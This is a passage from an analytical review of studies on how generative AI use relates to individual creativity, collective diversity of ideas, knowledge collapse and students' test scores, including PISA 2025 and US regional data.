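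This paper would offer the clearest inverted U in the research on creativity, but its published numbers can't all be right. The paper defines a person's originality score as the sum of the ratings of all their ideas, each from 1 to 3. Someone with 12 ideas must therefore score at least 12, but the moderate group's average score is 6.2. If the scores were averages instead of sums, they could not be higher than 3.

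The statistical test is also inconsistent with the averages. An F statistic measures the differences between groups relative to the variation within them. The reported averages and standard deviations for the number of ideas imply an F of about 600, but the paper gives 22.67. Also, the group without AI worked on paper while the others worked online. Cristofaro and Giardino advise managers to cap the number of AI interactions, but no one can rely on that advice unless they correct these figures.

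### Two studies, two opposite curves

Zang, Shao and Li (2024) studied how AI use relates to innovative behaviour, which broadly means coming up with new ideas at work and trying to put them into practice. As AI use increased, innovative behaviour followed a U-shaped curve in their survey and an inverted U in their experiment.

People answered the survey in several waves, so their mood on one day is less likely to have affected all their answers. But the survey is still open to selection effects, which random assignment in an experiment removes.

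Zang and colleagues explain the two curves by how employees see AI. In the survey, people who saw it as a challenge they could learn from became more innovative. In the experiment, people who saw it as an obstacle became less innovative, though this effect was weaker among those with more confidence in their own abilities.

It is unclear whether either curve has a turning point, which the tests proposed by Lind and Mehlum and by Simonsohn are designed to check. Zang and colleagues call the survey result the "Getting Better" effect, an odd name for a curve that starts by going down. A curve can have the positive squared term of a U without falling anywhere on the scale. Suppose innovative behaviour is 2 + 0.1x + 0.05x², where x is AI use on a scale from 1 to 7. The result rises all the way from 2.15 to 5.15, so the benefit grows at an increasing rate and nobody on the scale would do better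 by using less AI.

The paper's abstract reports curves but not the slopes at either end, which those tests require, so it does not establish either pattern. If neither curve turns, more AI use goes with more innovation in both studies, and they differ only in whether each extra unit of use brings more or less benefit than the one before.

If both curves do turn, people's choices could still explain the contradiction. In this invented example, AI helps moderate users most:

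| AI use | Innovation score without AI | Effect of AI | Score in a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Moderate | 52 | +4 | 56 |
| Heavy | 64 | +2 | 66 |

The light users might be experts who see little need for AI, the moderate users people whose managers told them to use it, and the heavy users enthusiasts who try everything new. An experiment that randomly assigned people to light, moderate or heavy use would find an inverted U, with effects of 0, 4 and 2. A survey of the same workplace would find a U, with scores of 60, 56 and 66. In that case, the experiment would be the better guide to what AI does, because the U in the survey would only reflect who uses AI at each level.

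The two methods may also measure different things. An experiment usually covers one task, and people required to use AI heavily may find it a nuisance. A survey covers ordinary work, where people have had time to learn when AI is useful. If so, heavy use could hurt at first and help later.

Whichever explanation is right, no single amount of AI use is best for creativity in every setting. Even "moderate" use differs between studies. In Huang's it meant four to six prompts in 15 minutes, and in Cristofaro and Giardino's it meant up to 15 exchanges in 90 minutes. The Chinese consultants used ChatGPT about four times a day and were more creative than colleagues without it, but the study did not randomly vary how much they used it. None of these studies shows whether three hours a day is too much for a designer.

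How people use generative AI may matter more for creativity than how much they use it. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes three studies from 2025 in which people worked on ideas with generative AI over several rounds. The joint creativity of the people and the AI did not improve with each round. People increasingly asked for lists of ideas without refining them, and the same kinds of prompt kept producing the same predictable suggestions. In the third study, people who exchanged criticism with the AI, reframed its proposals and refined them step by step did improve.

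This suggests another reading of Huang's result. Nine requests for more ideas count as the same amount of use as nine rounds of work on one idea, and Huang's time limit gave heavy users little time to develop a single idea.

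## Similarity of ideas across many users

People who get good ideas from an AI assistant may all be getting the same ones. Collective diversity, meaning how much people's ideas or texts differ from one another, can therefore fall even as each person's work improves.

Suppose a magazine asks ten writers for a short story about the sea. Working alone, they come up with ten different plots, and readers rate the stories 5 out of 10 on average. When all ten use the same chatbot, every story's rating rises to 6, but six of the stories are about a lighthouse keeper who picks up a strange signal. Of the 45 possible pairs of stories, 15 now share a plot.

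Someone who reads one story is better off, but someone who reads the whole issue gets five plots instead of ten. No writer has a reason to stop using the chatbot, because her story would score a point lower and the other lighthouse stories would still be in the issue. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off.

### How researchers measure similarity

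Real stories rarely share a plot so neatly, so researchers usually compare texts with embeddings. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and similar texts get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5), or 0.96.

Embeddings mix content with style, so two stories with different plots can score as similar because they sound alike. Measures that count shared word sequences detect copied phrases but miss a borrowed plot retold in new words.

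### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly split the writers into three groups. One worked alone, another could request one three-sentence story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and the third could request up to five. Then 600 other people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

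| | One AI idea available | Up to five AI ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, compared with no AI | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, compared with no AI | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Rise in similarity to the group's other stories (0–100 scale) | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Usefulness here meant whether the story suited its audience and could become a published book. The least creative writers gained most. Creativity was measured by a test that asks for ten words as different from one another as possible. With up to five AI ideas, these writers' novelty ratings rose by 10.7% and their usefulness ratings by 11.5%, which brought them level with the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing.

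Both increases in similarity were under one point, but they equaled about 11% and 9% of the range of scores among all the stories written without AI, which was only 8.1 points. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because a range depends on the most extreme stories. Similarity did not rise further when writers could get more ideas, though the ratings did.

Each rater read only six stories and judged them one at a time, so the ratings could hardly reflect how much a story resembled dozens of others. The writers also couldn't ask the AI their own questions. Everyone with the same topic got ideas from the same prompt, which probably made the ideas more alike than they would be in ordinary use.

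### Newer evidence on ideas and style

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People with AI help were 0.27 standard deviations more creative than people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse.

The second figure is much less reliable than the first. It rests on six comparisons with 1,017 participants, and one of them seems to compare human stories with stories that 60 models wrote, instead of comparing people with and without AI help. That would probably exaggerate the loss of variety, since people usually change what a model gives them. The pooled result supports the claim that AI help makes ideas more alike, but 0.86 is a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

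*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares ideas generated by GPT-3 or GPT-4 alone with human ideas. In all five datasets, the models' ideas were more alike than people's, with effect sizes from 0.38 to 5.54. These results show what would happen if everyone copied the output, which most people don't do.

Using different assistants may not make users' ideas much more varied. Singla and colleagues describe an "Artificial Hivemind" effect, in which different models also give similar answers, and training that makes models more accurate tends to make their output less varied. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people's writing converged even when they used models from different companies.

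It is unclear whether people's ideas converge as much as their wording. Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models kept the core content but made the style more uniform, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a paper on academic writing. Similarly, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that in completed competition entries, AI made the way people expressed and assembled their solutions more standard without necessarily narrowing their strategies. Competitors have a good reason to look for strategies that others have missed, but the writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment did not.

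### Paying people to be original

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether people who use AI write more varied texts when they are paid for originality. They ran two randomized experiments, with plans published in advance. In one, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the other, 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had to use a chatbot at least once but could otherwise use it however they liked. The researchers promised half of the participants bonuses for the most original entries, and the other half bonuses for meeting a standard of technical quality.

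The chatbot's first drafts were very alike, and many of the stories began with someone waking up. People then edited the drafts or asked for changes. By the embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final texts were. The final texts were still more alike than unassisted ones, and this difference was statistically significant in 19 of 28 tests. The tests overlap, though, because they apply seven related measures to the same texts.

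Among people with AI, the originality bonus made the camera pitches significantly more varied on six of the seven measures. Stories were usually more varied with the bonus too, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with the bonus, texts written with AI were less varied than texts written without it.

People offered the originality bonus kept using the chatbot but copied less from it. In the pitch experiment, the median share of the final text copied word for word from the chatbot was 67% with the originality bonus and 87% with the quality bonus. Extra prompting helped less. In the story experiment, people with the originality bonus spent up to 50% more time writing prompts but gained little from it.

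The bonuses also differed in how people could earn them. The originality group imagined a contest with thousands of entries and competed for a limited number of prizes, while anyone in the quality group could earn a bonus by doing well enough. The competition itself may have made the originality group try harder to stand out.

Writers who copied little produced stories about as varied as those written without AI. But people chose how much to copy, and some who copied little were confident writers who disliked the AI's drafts. People with more experience of AI tended to copy more, so practice had apparently not taught them to use it in more original ways, though they may have had other aims.

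The originality bonus also slightly lowered the pitches' technical quality, as judged by an AI model. But when Jo and Raghavan compared pitches with the same quality score, those written for the bonus were still more varied, so worse writing alone does not explain their variety.

### The share of people who use AI

The loss of variety depends on how many people use a chatbot as well as on how much each of them takes from it. If a chatbot often suggests stories about lighthouses but only one of a magazine's ten writers uses it, the magazine won't be filled with lighthouse stories.

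Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula that separates the two. Let x be the share of people who use AI. If we pick two texts at random, both come from non-users with probability (1 − x)², both from users with probability x², and one from each with probability 2x(1 − x). The average difference between texts is therefore:

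diversity = (1 − x)²D_H + x²D_A + 2x(1 − x)D_HA

D_H is the average difference between two texts by non-users, D_A between two texts by users, and D_HA between a user's text and a non-user's. In an invented example, these are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.65, and AI raises a text's quality from 5 to 6.

| Share using AI | Average quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 0.600 |
| 25% | 5.25 | 0.606 |
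| 50% | 5.50 | 0.575 |
| 75% | 5.75 | 0.506 |
| 100% | 6.00 | 0.400 |

The first users slightly increase diversity here, because the assistant suggests things that people would not have thought of. Diversity falls by 0.106 when the last quarter of the population adopts it. Average quality rises by the same amount at every step. With the similarity measure that Nguyen and colleagues use, each new user can never have a more favorable effect on diversity than the one before.

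How heavily people use the assistant affects D_A and D_HA, not x. Suppose a fifth of people copy the assistant's text outright, so that D_A is 0.20. If the other two numbers stay the same, diversity is still 0.600. If everyone uses the assistant lightly and D_A is 0.50, diversity falls to 0.50. Light use by everyone can therefore reduce diversity more than heavy use by a few, even though each light user's work looks quite distinctive.

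Nguyen and colleagues estimated the real values from eight creative tasks, collecting 50 texts for each task and each way of working. One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested an illusion, a passing cloud and aliens stealing energy, while the AI gave three versions of an answer about dark matter.

Diversity generally fell as a larger share of people used AI. It fell most steeply when they copied the AI's answer, and less when they edited the AI's draft or had the AI finish theirs. Having the AI finish a person's draft produced better work than having the person edit the AI's draft, but it saved almost no time. Copying improved quality and saved time the most, so people in a hurry are most likely to choose it.

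Letting people develop ideas with the AI in smaller steps reduced the loss of diversity, and so did using a mixture of models and personas (characters the AI adopts). These results are more hopeful than the "Artificial Hivemind" findings, perhaps because personas add variety that changing models alone does not. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model of when personalised assistants can preserve differences between writers.

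Nguyen and colleagues calculated the effect of changing the share of AI users by mixing texts from separate groups, not by varying the share in a real community. This assumes that users do not influence non-users. But people who don't use AI still read the work of people who do, and may pick up its ideas and style.

### Narrower topics in science

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for the same conflict between individual and collective results in 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. A language model they trained to classify papers by title and abstract identified 310,957 that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

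Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers, measured by the spread of their embeddings. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, although the first group covered a slightly wider range of topics.

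This is weak evidence about chatbots. Most of the AI in these papers was older machine learning, used for jobs such as finding patterns in data. Hao and colleagues think the topics were narrower because scientists used AI where data were plentiful, which is a different cause from many people receiving the same suggestions. Their results since 2023, when generative AI became widespread, are similar but preliminary.

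The comparison does not fully support the claim, also in the paper's abstract, that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. AI papers covered a narrower range than other papers, but they made up 0.75% of the total, so they can hardly narrow science as a whole. If their topics are unlike the rest, they may even add variety, as the first AI users do in the table above. Scientists also chose whether to use AI, so the researchers cannot fully establish that it caused these differences.

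### How shared knowledge could collapse

Even if everyone's work stays distinctive, people who get good answers from AI may stop learning things that others would later have used. Acemoglu and colleagues explore where this could lead in a theoretical model of "knowledge collapse", which contains no data on how people behave.

In the model, each generation makes decisions that require two kinds of knowledge. An investor needs general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of her own situation, such as when she will need the money. Her effort to learn about her own situation also adds a little to general knowledge, which the next generation inherits. She gains nothing from that addition, so she ignores it when deciding how much effort to make. Similarly, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug benefits from fixing her own program, but posting the solution on Stack Overflow,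 a question-and-answer site for programmers, mostly helps others.

AI gives each person advice about her own situation. Her payoff is:

payoff = G(X)Δ_G + G(X)G(Y)Δ_X − e^α/α

X is how precise general knowledge is, and Y is how precisely she knows her own situation. G gives the chance of a good enough judgment at a given precision. Δ_G is the value of general knowledge alone, Δ_X is the extra value of having both kinds, and the last term is the burden of her effort, e. Both her effort and the AI's accuracy increase Y. Because G rises more slowly as precision increases, better AI advice makes her effort less worthwhile. More general knowledge makes her effort more worthwhile, because G(X) multiplies G(Y).

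General knowledge also goes out of date, for example when new diseases appear. The next generation inherits:

X_next = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X + A)]

A is what the current generation's learning adds, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. If X is 4, A is 1 and Σ² is 0.05, X_next is 1/(0.05 + 0.2), which is also 4. If AI halves people's effort, A falls to 0.5 and the next generation inherits about 3.7. If effort fell no further, X would eventually settle at about 2.9. But with less general knowledge, people gain less from learning about their own situation, so their effort falls again.

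Whether this decline stops depends mainly on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Economists call this the elasticity of effort. Its critical value in the model is 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%.

When almost no general knowledge is left and the remainder halves, maintaining it takes only a quarter of the previous effort. If the elasticity is 2, people halve their effort, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

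If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but does not cause it to collapse. If it is above 4, general knowledge eventually disappears once AI accuracy passes a certain level, however much knowledge the community starts with. Below that level of accuracy, a community keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough, and more accurate AI raises the amount it needs.

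In the model, people's long-run welfare can rise as AI becomes more accurate, but it eventually falls. This inverted U depends on the AI's accuracy, whereas Amara's curve depended on how much of her work she handed over. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from the MIT centre that published the model, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot".

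### Which assumptions matter

The collapse is so damaging in the model because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that knowledge of one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge. This may be true of a doctor who sees a patient's symptoms but does not understand the disease. It is less convincing for an investor who follows an AI's advice. She may do well without knowing what a bond is, because the AI can use its own general knowledge to choose a fund.

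Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that learning about one's own situation always adds to general knowledge. They show that their results hold if the link is weaker, although collapse then requires an even higher elasticity. If there is no link, cutting effort no longer reduces what people add to general knowledge.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, objects that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. It also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension where AI makes its own discoveries. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. AI already produces new results in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematical proof, so the extension is a better guide than the main model in those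 fields.

Evidence from outside the model is limited. The critique cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, and Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the site's decline to people asking chatbots instead. This fits the idea that people contribute less when they can get a private answer. But some of the missing posts may have repeated questions that others had already answered, so new knowledge may have fallen by less than 25%. Riva and colleagues call the collapse a theoretical possibility that nobody has observed in an organisation.

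Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could deliberately limit the accuracy of AI advice, after a temporary ban if general knowledge has already fallen too far. According to the critique, this is politically infeasible, and it would be better to improve how people pool knowledge they have checked. In the model, better pooling always helps because each person's effort benefits more people. The Stone Center adds that mandatory training, as in medicine, makes learning depend less on its immediate rewards, which lowers the risk of a collapse in general knowledge.

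Giving everyone the same AI assistant may not be a good way to pool knowledge. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents another theoretical model, in which replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

The knowledge-collapse model gives everyone the same AI, so it does not directly show what happens when only some people use it. But general knowledge depends on the total that people add. If 100 people each add one unit, the total falls to 80 whether 20 of them stop learning or all 100 learn a fifth less. So a community can lose as much from a small cut in everyone's effort as from a few people depending on AI completely, though tests of individual skill would be more likely to detect the complete dependence.

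## Frequency of AI use and school results

PISA 2025 is the largest test of individual skill that also includes questions about AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs PISA every few years to measure how well 15-year-olds can apply what they have learned. Schleicher (2026), the OECD's director for education, reports in *PISA 2025*, his commentary on the results, that more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part. They took the test without a chatbot, so it measures unassisted performance.

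Newspapers interpreted the results differently. The Star's headline, *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*, suggests that chatbots are bad for learning. Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, describes a "Goldilocks effect", in which students who use AI a moderate amount do well. Both fit some of the numbers, but neither shows what would happen if a student changed how often they used AI.

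### Four questions about AI

According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the main report, students said how often they used chatbots to summarise a text they had to read, to do preliminary research on a new topic, to draft texts for writing assignments and, more vaguely, "to help me learn". The five possible answers were never or almost never, once or twice a year, once or twice a month, once or twice a week, and daily or almost daily.

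On average across OECD countries, 14% of students said they never or almost never used AI for any of the four purposes they were asked about, while about one in five used it almost daily. According to the summary in the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% used it at least weekly to help them learn.

The OECD compared science scores at each level of use. Science was the main subject of PISA 2025, and the OECD average was 482 points. Schleicher treats 20 points as roughly a year of learning. That is also about a fifth of a standard deviation, which PISA's designers originally set at 100 points.

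Students from better-off families tend to score higher, so the OECD used a regression to estimate the average score at each level of AI use if all students' families had the same economic, social and cultural status. The regression did not account for earlier grades or motivation.

The OECD also ran a separate regression for each purpose, so a "non-user" in one comparison can be a heavy user in another. A student who has a chatbot explain mathematics to her every evening but writes her own essays counts as a daily user for learning and a non-user for drafting. Most of the "non-users" in the first three comparisons may therefore use AI for something else.

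### Scores at each level of use

Students who never or almost never drafted texts with AI scored 509, while those who did so almost every day scored 481, according to The Star. The 28-point gap is equivalent to about 1.4 years of learning. The table shows how the pattern varies by purpose, after adjustment for social background.

| Purpose | Never | Once or twice a year | Once or twice a month | Once or twice a week | Almost daily |
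|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting texts | 509, highest | lower | slightly above yearly users | slightly above yearly users | 481 |
| Summarising texts, or researching a topic | highest | lower | clearly above yearly users | clearly above yearly users | below monthly and weekly users |
| "To help me learn" | level with weekly users | lower | lower | level with non-users | lower |

For the three specific tasks, students who did not use AI scored about 20 points higher on average than those who did. Among users, those who used it between once a month and twice a week did better than those who used it less often or daily. Their advantage was clear for summarising and research, and smaller for drafting.

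These scores form an inverted U only if we leave out the non-users. Non-users score high, and scores drop among students who use AI once or twice a year, rise among moderate users and drop again among daily users. No group of users outscored the non-users on these three tasks, so the scores don't show a turning point, which would require some amount of AI use to be better than none.

Students who used AI weekly "to help me learn" scored about the same as non-users, while everyone else scored lower, including those who used it once or twice a month. Monthly users did fairly well in the comparison for summarising, where they count as "moderate", but they were among the weaker groups when the use was "to help me learn". Advice to use AI "in moderation" therefore leaves unclear how often to use it.

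The Star reports that weekly users in this last comparison outperformed all their peers, including those who never used AI. The OECD says weekly users and non-users had similar scores. Both can be true if weekly users were ahead by only a few points, which the OECD might well call similar. A lead that small would give non-users little reason to start using AI.

In its press release, the OECD (2026) advises using AI and digital tools carefully, in moderation and for clearly defined purposes. The advice may be good for other reasons, but it follows from the test results only if AI use caused the differences in scores.

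### Whether AI use caused the differences

If AI use caused these score differences, a student who had never summarised a text with AI would lower her science score by doing it twice a year, then partly raise it again by doing it every week. It is hard to see how this could happen.

The effect of such rare use must also be tiny. Suppose a school year has 900 hours of lessons and raises a student's score by 20 points. If she gives AI two one-hour tasks that would have taught her as much as two hours of lessons, she loses 2/900 of 20 points, or less than a twentieth of a point. The OECD could not detect a difference that small. Almost all of the gap between non-users and yearly users must therefore come from differences between the students.

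The moderate users scored closer to the non-users than the yearly users did. If selection alone can produce the larger gap, it could also produce the smaller one, although nobody can tell from these data whether it does.

Daily use could plausibly do harm, but even then AI is unlikely to account for the whole 28-point gap. Students in England took the test between February and May 2025, according to the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment's national report, *PISA 2025* (2026). ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so they had used it for at most two and a half years, in which students normally gain about 50 points. For AI to explain the whole gap, a student would have to have used it daily from the start and lost more than half of what she would have learned in science, just from having a chatbot draft her writing assignments.

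The Turkish trial allows a rough but more realistic estimate of the loss. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower in the exam. If daily users lost 17% of everything they would have learned in two and a half years, they would be 8 or 9 points behind, less than a third of the actual gap. This estimate assumes that they used AI in the most harmful way for all their science work. It could still be too low, because students in the trial had already covered the topics and may have lost more than 17% of what practice would have taught them.

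### Who the users are

Students who do not use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families than frequent users do. The OECD suggests that some non-users lack devices, a stable internet connection or paid AI tools. Social background therefore cannot explain why non-users score higher, and a comparison that did not adjust for background would make AI look better than one that did.

Differences in attitude are a better explanation. The OECD asked students how interested they were in learning for its own sake, how readily they sought help and how curious they were. Motivation was generally highest among weekly users, whatever they used AI for, and about as high among students who never used it for summarising or drafting. Science scores follow much the same pattern, so the groups that did best may simply have had more motivated students.

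Students who never used AI for the specific tasks also said they sought help more than occasional users did. They may ask a teacher when they are stuck. Some occasional users may do little schoolwork of any kind and so have few occasions to use a chatbot, but the data cannot confirm this.

Daily users were the most curious group, whatever they used AI for, but still had low scores. They may have lost something by using AI so much, or they may be students who like exploring with a chatbot but were struggling at school before they had one. Schleicher mentions that struggling students may be more likely to rely on AI.

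Whether weekly use of AI for summarising looks helpful or harmful depends on the comparison group. Weekly users have worse results than non-users but better results than yearly users. Yearly users could serve as a baseline because their AI use can barely have affected them. But weekly users are more motivated than yearly users, so this comparison makes weekly use look better than it is. The comparison with non-users may make it look worse than it is.

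The answers also don't show how students used the chatbot. In an expert reaction for Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report*, educational technology researcher María del Mar Sánchez Vera objects that the questions are very general and rely on what students say they do. A student who uses AI in class to look for errors in a scientific model, with a teacher's supervision, and one who has it complete her homework might both answer "once or twice a week", although they are using it very differently.

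The OECD accepts that its figures may reflect who adopts AI and how they use it, and do not necessarily mean that AI lowers science scores. Schleicher is more worried, arguing that few countries would give millions of children a new vaccine without clinical trials, yet schools adopt new technology with far less testing.

### Differences between countries

The relationship between drafting with AI and science scores varies widely from place to place. According to Schleicher, students who regularly drafted with AI scored 29 points lower in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand. In Thailand and Macao, students who did so weekly or daily scored 24 and 21 points higher than their classmates.

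These differences more likely reflect which students use chatbots in each country than the effect of AI. The chatbots are much the same in New Zealand and Thailand, but if AI caused the differences, drafting with one would set students back nearly two years of learning in New Zealand and put them more than a year ahead in Thailand. In Thailand, where the average science score is 432, regular use may indicate a good internet connection or an ambitious school. Teachers may also set different kinds of writing assignments. The Canadian and New Zealand figures need some extra caution because neither country met all of PISA's sampling standards.

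Countries where students use AI more tend to have lower average science scores. But the overall level of AI use accounts for only 16% of the variation in scores between countries, and the best-performing systems differ a great deal in their approach. Korea and Singapore have large national programmes for digital learning, and Singapore's explicitly includes AI, while students in Japan and Estonia use AI less. The Star reports that almost 40% of Japanese students never use it for schoolwork, compared with 4% in Vietnam. The OECD suggests that lower-scoring systems may have taken up AI faster to help their students catch up, in which case low scores would have led to more AI use.

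Changes in science scores since 2022 do not suggest large losses from AI. Schleicher names nine education systems besides Vietnam where more than 40% of students draft texts with AI at least weekly. The table shows how their average science scores changed between 2022 and 2025, when the OECD average fell by 3 points.

| System | Change in science score |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | +26 |
| Thailand | +23 |
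| Saudi Arabia | +23 |
| Türkiye | +18 |
| Philippines | +17 |
| Mongolia | +12 |
| Ukrainian regions (17 of 27) | −1 |
| Macao | −2 |
| Singapore | −2 |

Most of the systems that improved started with low scores and may be catching up for reasons unrelated to AI, so the table doesn't show that drafting with chatbots helps. But if frequent drafting with chatbots set students back by anything like a year of learning, we would expect the table to include at least some large falls in scores.

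Hong writes that PISA found AI "has led to a decline" in students' skills and test scores, but the OECD does not say this. Average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, and about half of the fall came after 2022, so the timing alone does not rule out chatbots as a cause. However, most of the decline had already appeared among 9- and 10-year-olds in a separate international reading test in 2016 and 2021, before any of them could have used ChatGPT.

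Reading scores in Spain fell by 33 points among better-off students but by only 15 among the most disadvantaged. In the Science Media Centre's collection, the sociologist Tatiana Íñiguez Berrozpe argues that neither phones nor AI can explain this difference. But better-off students use AI more often, so this is roughly what we would see if AI were doing harm. A stronger reason to doubt that AI is the cause is that the OECD found a similar pattern across its members between 2018 and 2025, and four of those seven years were before ChatGPT.

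### Students who learn to check AI output

Around six in ten students said they had assessed the quality of AI-generated information in lessons. Among these students, those who used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher than those who used it less often or never. The Star reports that daily users scored 13 points higher if they were regularly asked to assess AI output in lessons.

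Students from better-off families were more likely to report lessons in assessing AI output. After the OECD accounted for the social background of students and schools, students who had assessed AI output did not score higher in science on average, so this result does not show that the lessons make frequent use safe. Students who know that chatbots make mistakes might check the answers, but checking an explanation of photosynthesis takes some knowledge of photosynthesis.

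Students who had assessed online information of any kind scored higher. About eight in ten had done this in lessons. Good schools may be more likely to teach students to check sources, so the lessons themselves may explain little of the difference in scores. The OECD suggests that judging AI output may require both general skill in judging sources and an understanding of how AI produces its answers.

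Schools could settle the question fairly cheaply with a trial that gives randomly chosen classes a term of lessons on checking chatbot answers, then compares their science scores with those of the other classes. Without a trial, the 13 points are a reason to try the lessons but a poor estimate of how much they would help.

### Hours spent on digital devices

PISA also asked students how long they spent on digital devices at school, and here scores do rise and then fall as time increases. Students who used devices for learning for up to five hours a day did better in science than both non-users and those who used them for longer. Students who used devices for leisure at school for up to an hour a day scored highest, and scores fell steadily with longer use.

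The OECD suggests that students who never use devices to learn at school may score low because their schools are short of devices or poorly prepared to teach with them. This might be why the curve for devices starts low while the curves for AI start high. Schools mostly decide whether a class uses laptops, but students usually decide for themselves whether to have a chatbot write their essays, and those who choose not to may be unusually conscientious.

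According to Schleicher, students who spent five to seven hours a day on leisure activities on devices at school scored 72 points lower than those who spent up to an hour, after the OECD accounted for the social background of students and schools. The gap is equivalent to about three and a half years of learning. But only 2% of students spent that long on leisure activities, and a student who spends five hours of the school day on games and social media is hardly taking part in lessons. Such a student would probably still do badly in science if the school confiscated their phone, unless the cause of their inattention also changed.

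Students who said that digital devices distracted their classmates in most or all science lessons scored 11 points lower than those who reported no such distraction, after adjustment for social background. This smaller gap may be closer to the effect of distraction itself, but even it is ambiguous, because students use their phones more when they find a lesson boring or too difficult.

Countries where more schools ban phones tend to have lower science scores, but the OECD suggests that the low scores may have led to the bans. Frequent AI use could be linked to low scores for a similar reason, if students turn to a chatbot because they are already behind.

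### Test scores where students use ChatGPT more

Students may misremember how often they use AI, or prefer not to say. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) instead uses internet data from different parts of the United States. ChatGPT activity fell sharply when schools closed for the summer in 2023 and 2024. A bigger fall in an area suggests that a larger share of its ChatGPT use was for schoolwork.

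The measure is average activity in term time divided by average activity in summer. Term time included January to April and mid-September to mid-December, when nearly all schools are open. Summer ran from 16 June to 15 August, when nearly all are closed. If an area's activity averages 90 in term time and 60 in summer, the ratio is 1.5. The typical ratio was above 1.5 in both years.

The paper measures activity by Google searches for "chatgpt", because Google publishes figures for both states and metropolitan areas. For 15 states, the author also had the number of visits to the ChatGPT website. The two measures rose and fell together closely, with a correlation of at least 0.939 in each state.

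The author then estimated:

score = state effect + year effect + β × (term-time activity ÷ summer activity)

The first two terms account for lasting differences between states, such as wealth, and for nationwide changes, such as schools' recovery from the pandemic. β is how much scores differ when the ratio is higher by 1.

Places that took up ChatGPT quickly might also have recovered from the pandemic at a different speed, which would bias β. To check for this, the author ran the same analysis on children in grades 3 to 8, who are roughly 8 to 14 years old. The younger ones were unlikely to be using chatbots for schoolwork in 2023 and 2024, so an apparent effect on them would suggest bias. This is called a placebo test because it tests for an effect in people who did not get the treatment.

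The placebo estimates were close to zero, at 0.001 in mathematics and −0.009 in reading. The largest, about −0.015, were for grades 7 and 8, where some children may well have used ChatGPT. Even these estimates were about 3% of a standard deviation.

For high-school students, the outcome was the percentage who met the required standard on state and national tests. The estimates of β were 0.45 for mathematics, 0.35 for English and 1.26 for science, and none was statistically significant. These estimates would imply that if an area's ratio rose from 1.5 to 1.6, the share of its students who met the standard would rise by between 0.03 and 0.13 percentage points.

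The margins of error are fairly narrow. The ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.5 across areas. For an area one standard deviation above average, the 95% range for the share of students meeting the mathematics standard runs from about 0.7 percentage points lower to about 1.2 points higher.

A few results for particular grades were statistically significant but inconsistent. When the author also adjusted for local demographics, a higher ratio went with better English results in grades 9, 10 and 12 but worse results in grade 11. With this many estimates, chance alone would produce some significant results. The estimates for the SAT and ACT, the two main American college-entrance exams, were all slightly negative in the main analysis but far too imprecise to mean much, because they came from only 102 state averages.

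### What the regional study could miss

Large losses among a few students would barely change an area's average. Suppose an area has a high ratio because an extra 5 students in every 100 use ChatGPT to avoid work, and each of them loses 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as in the Turkish trial. The area's average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, and roughly 0.4% of its students would drop below the standard. The study could not distinguish a loss that small from zero. If an extra 30 students in every 100 lost as much, about 2.4% would drop below the standard, and the study should have detected it.

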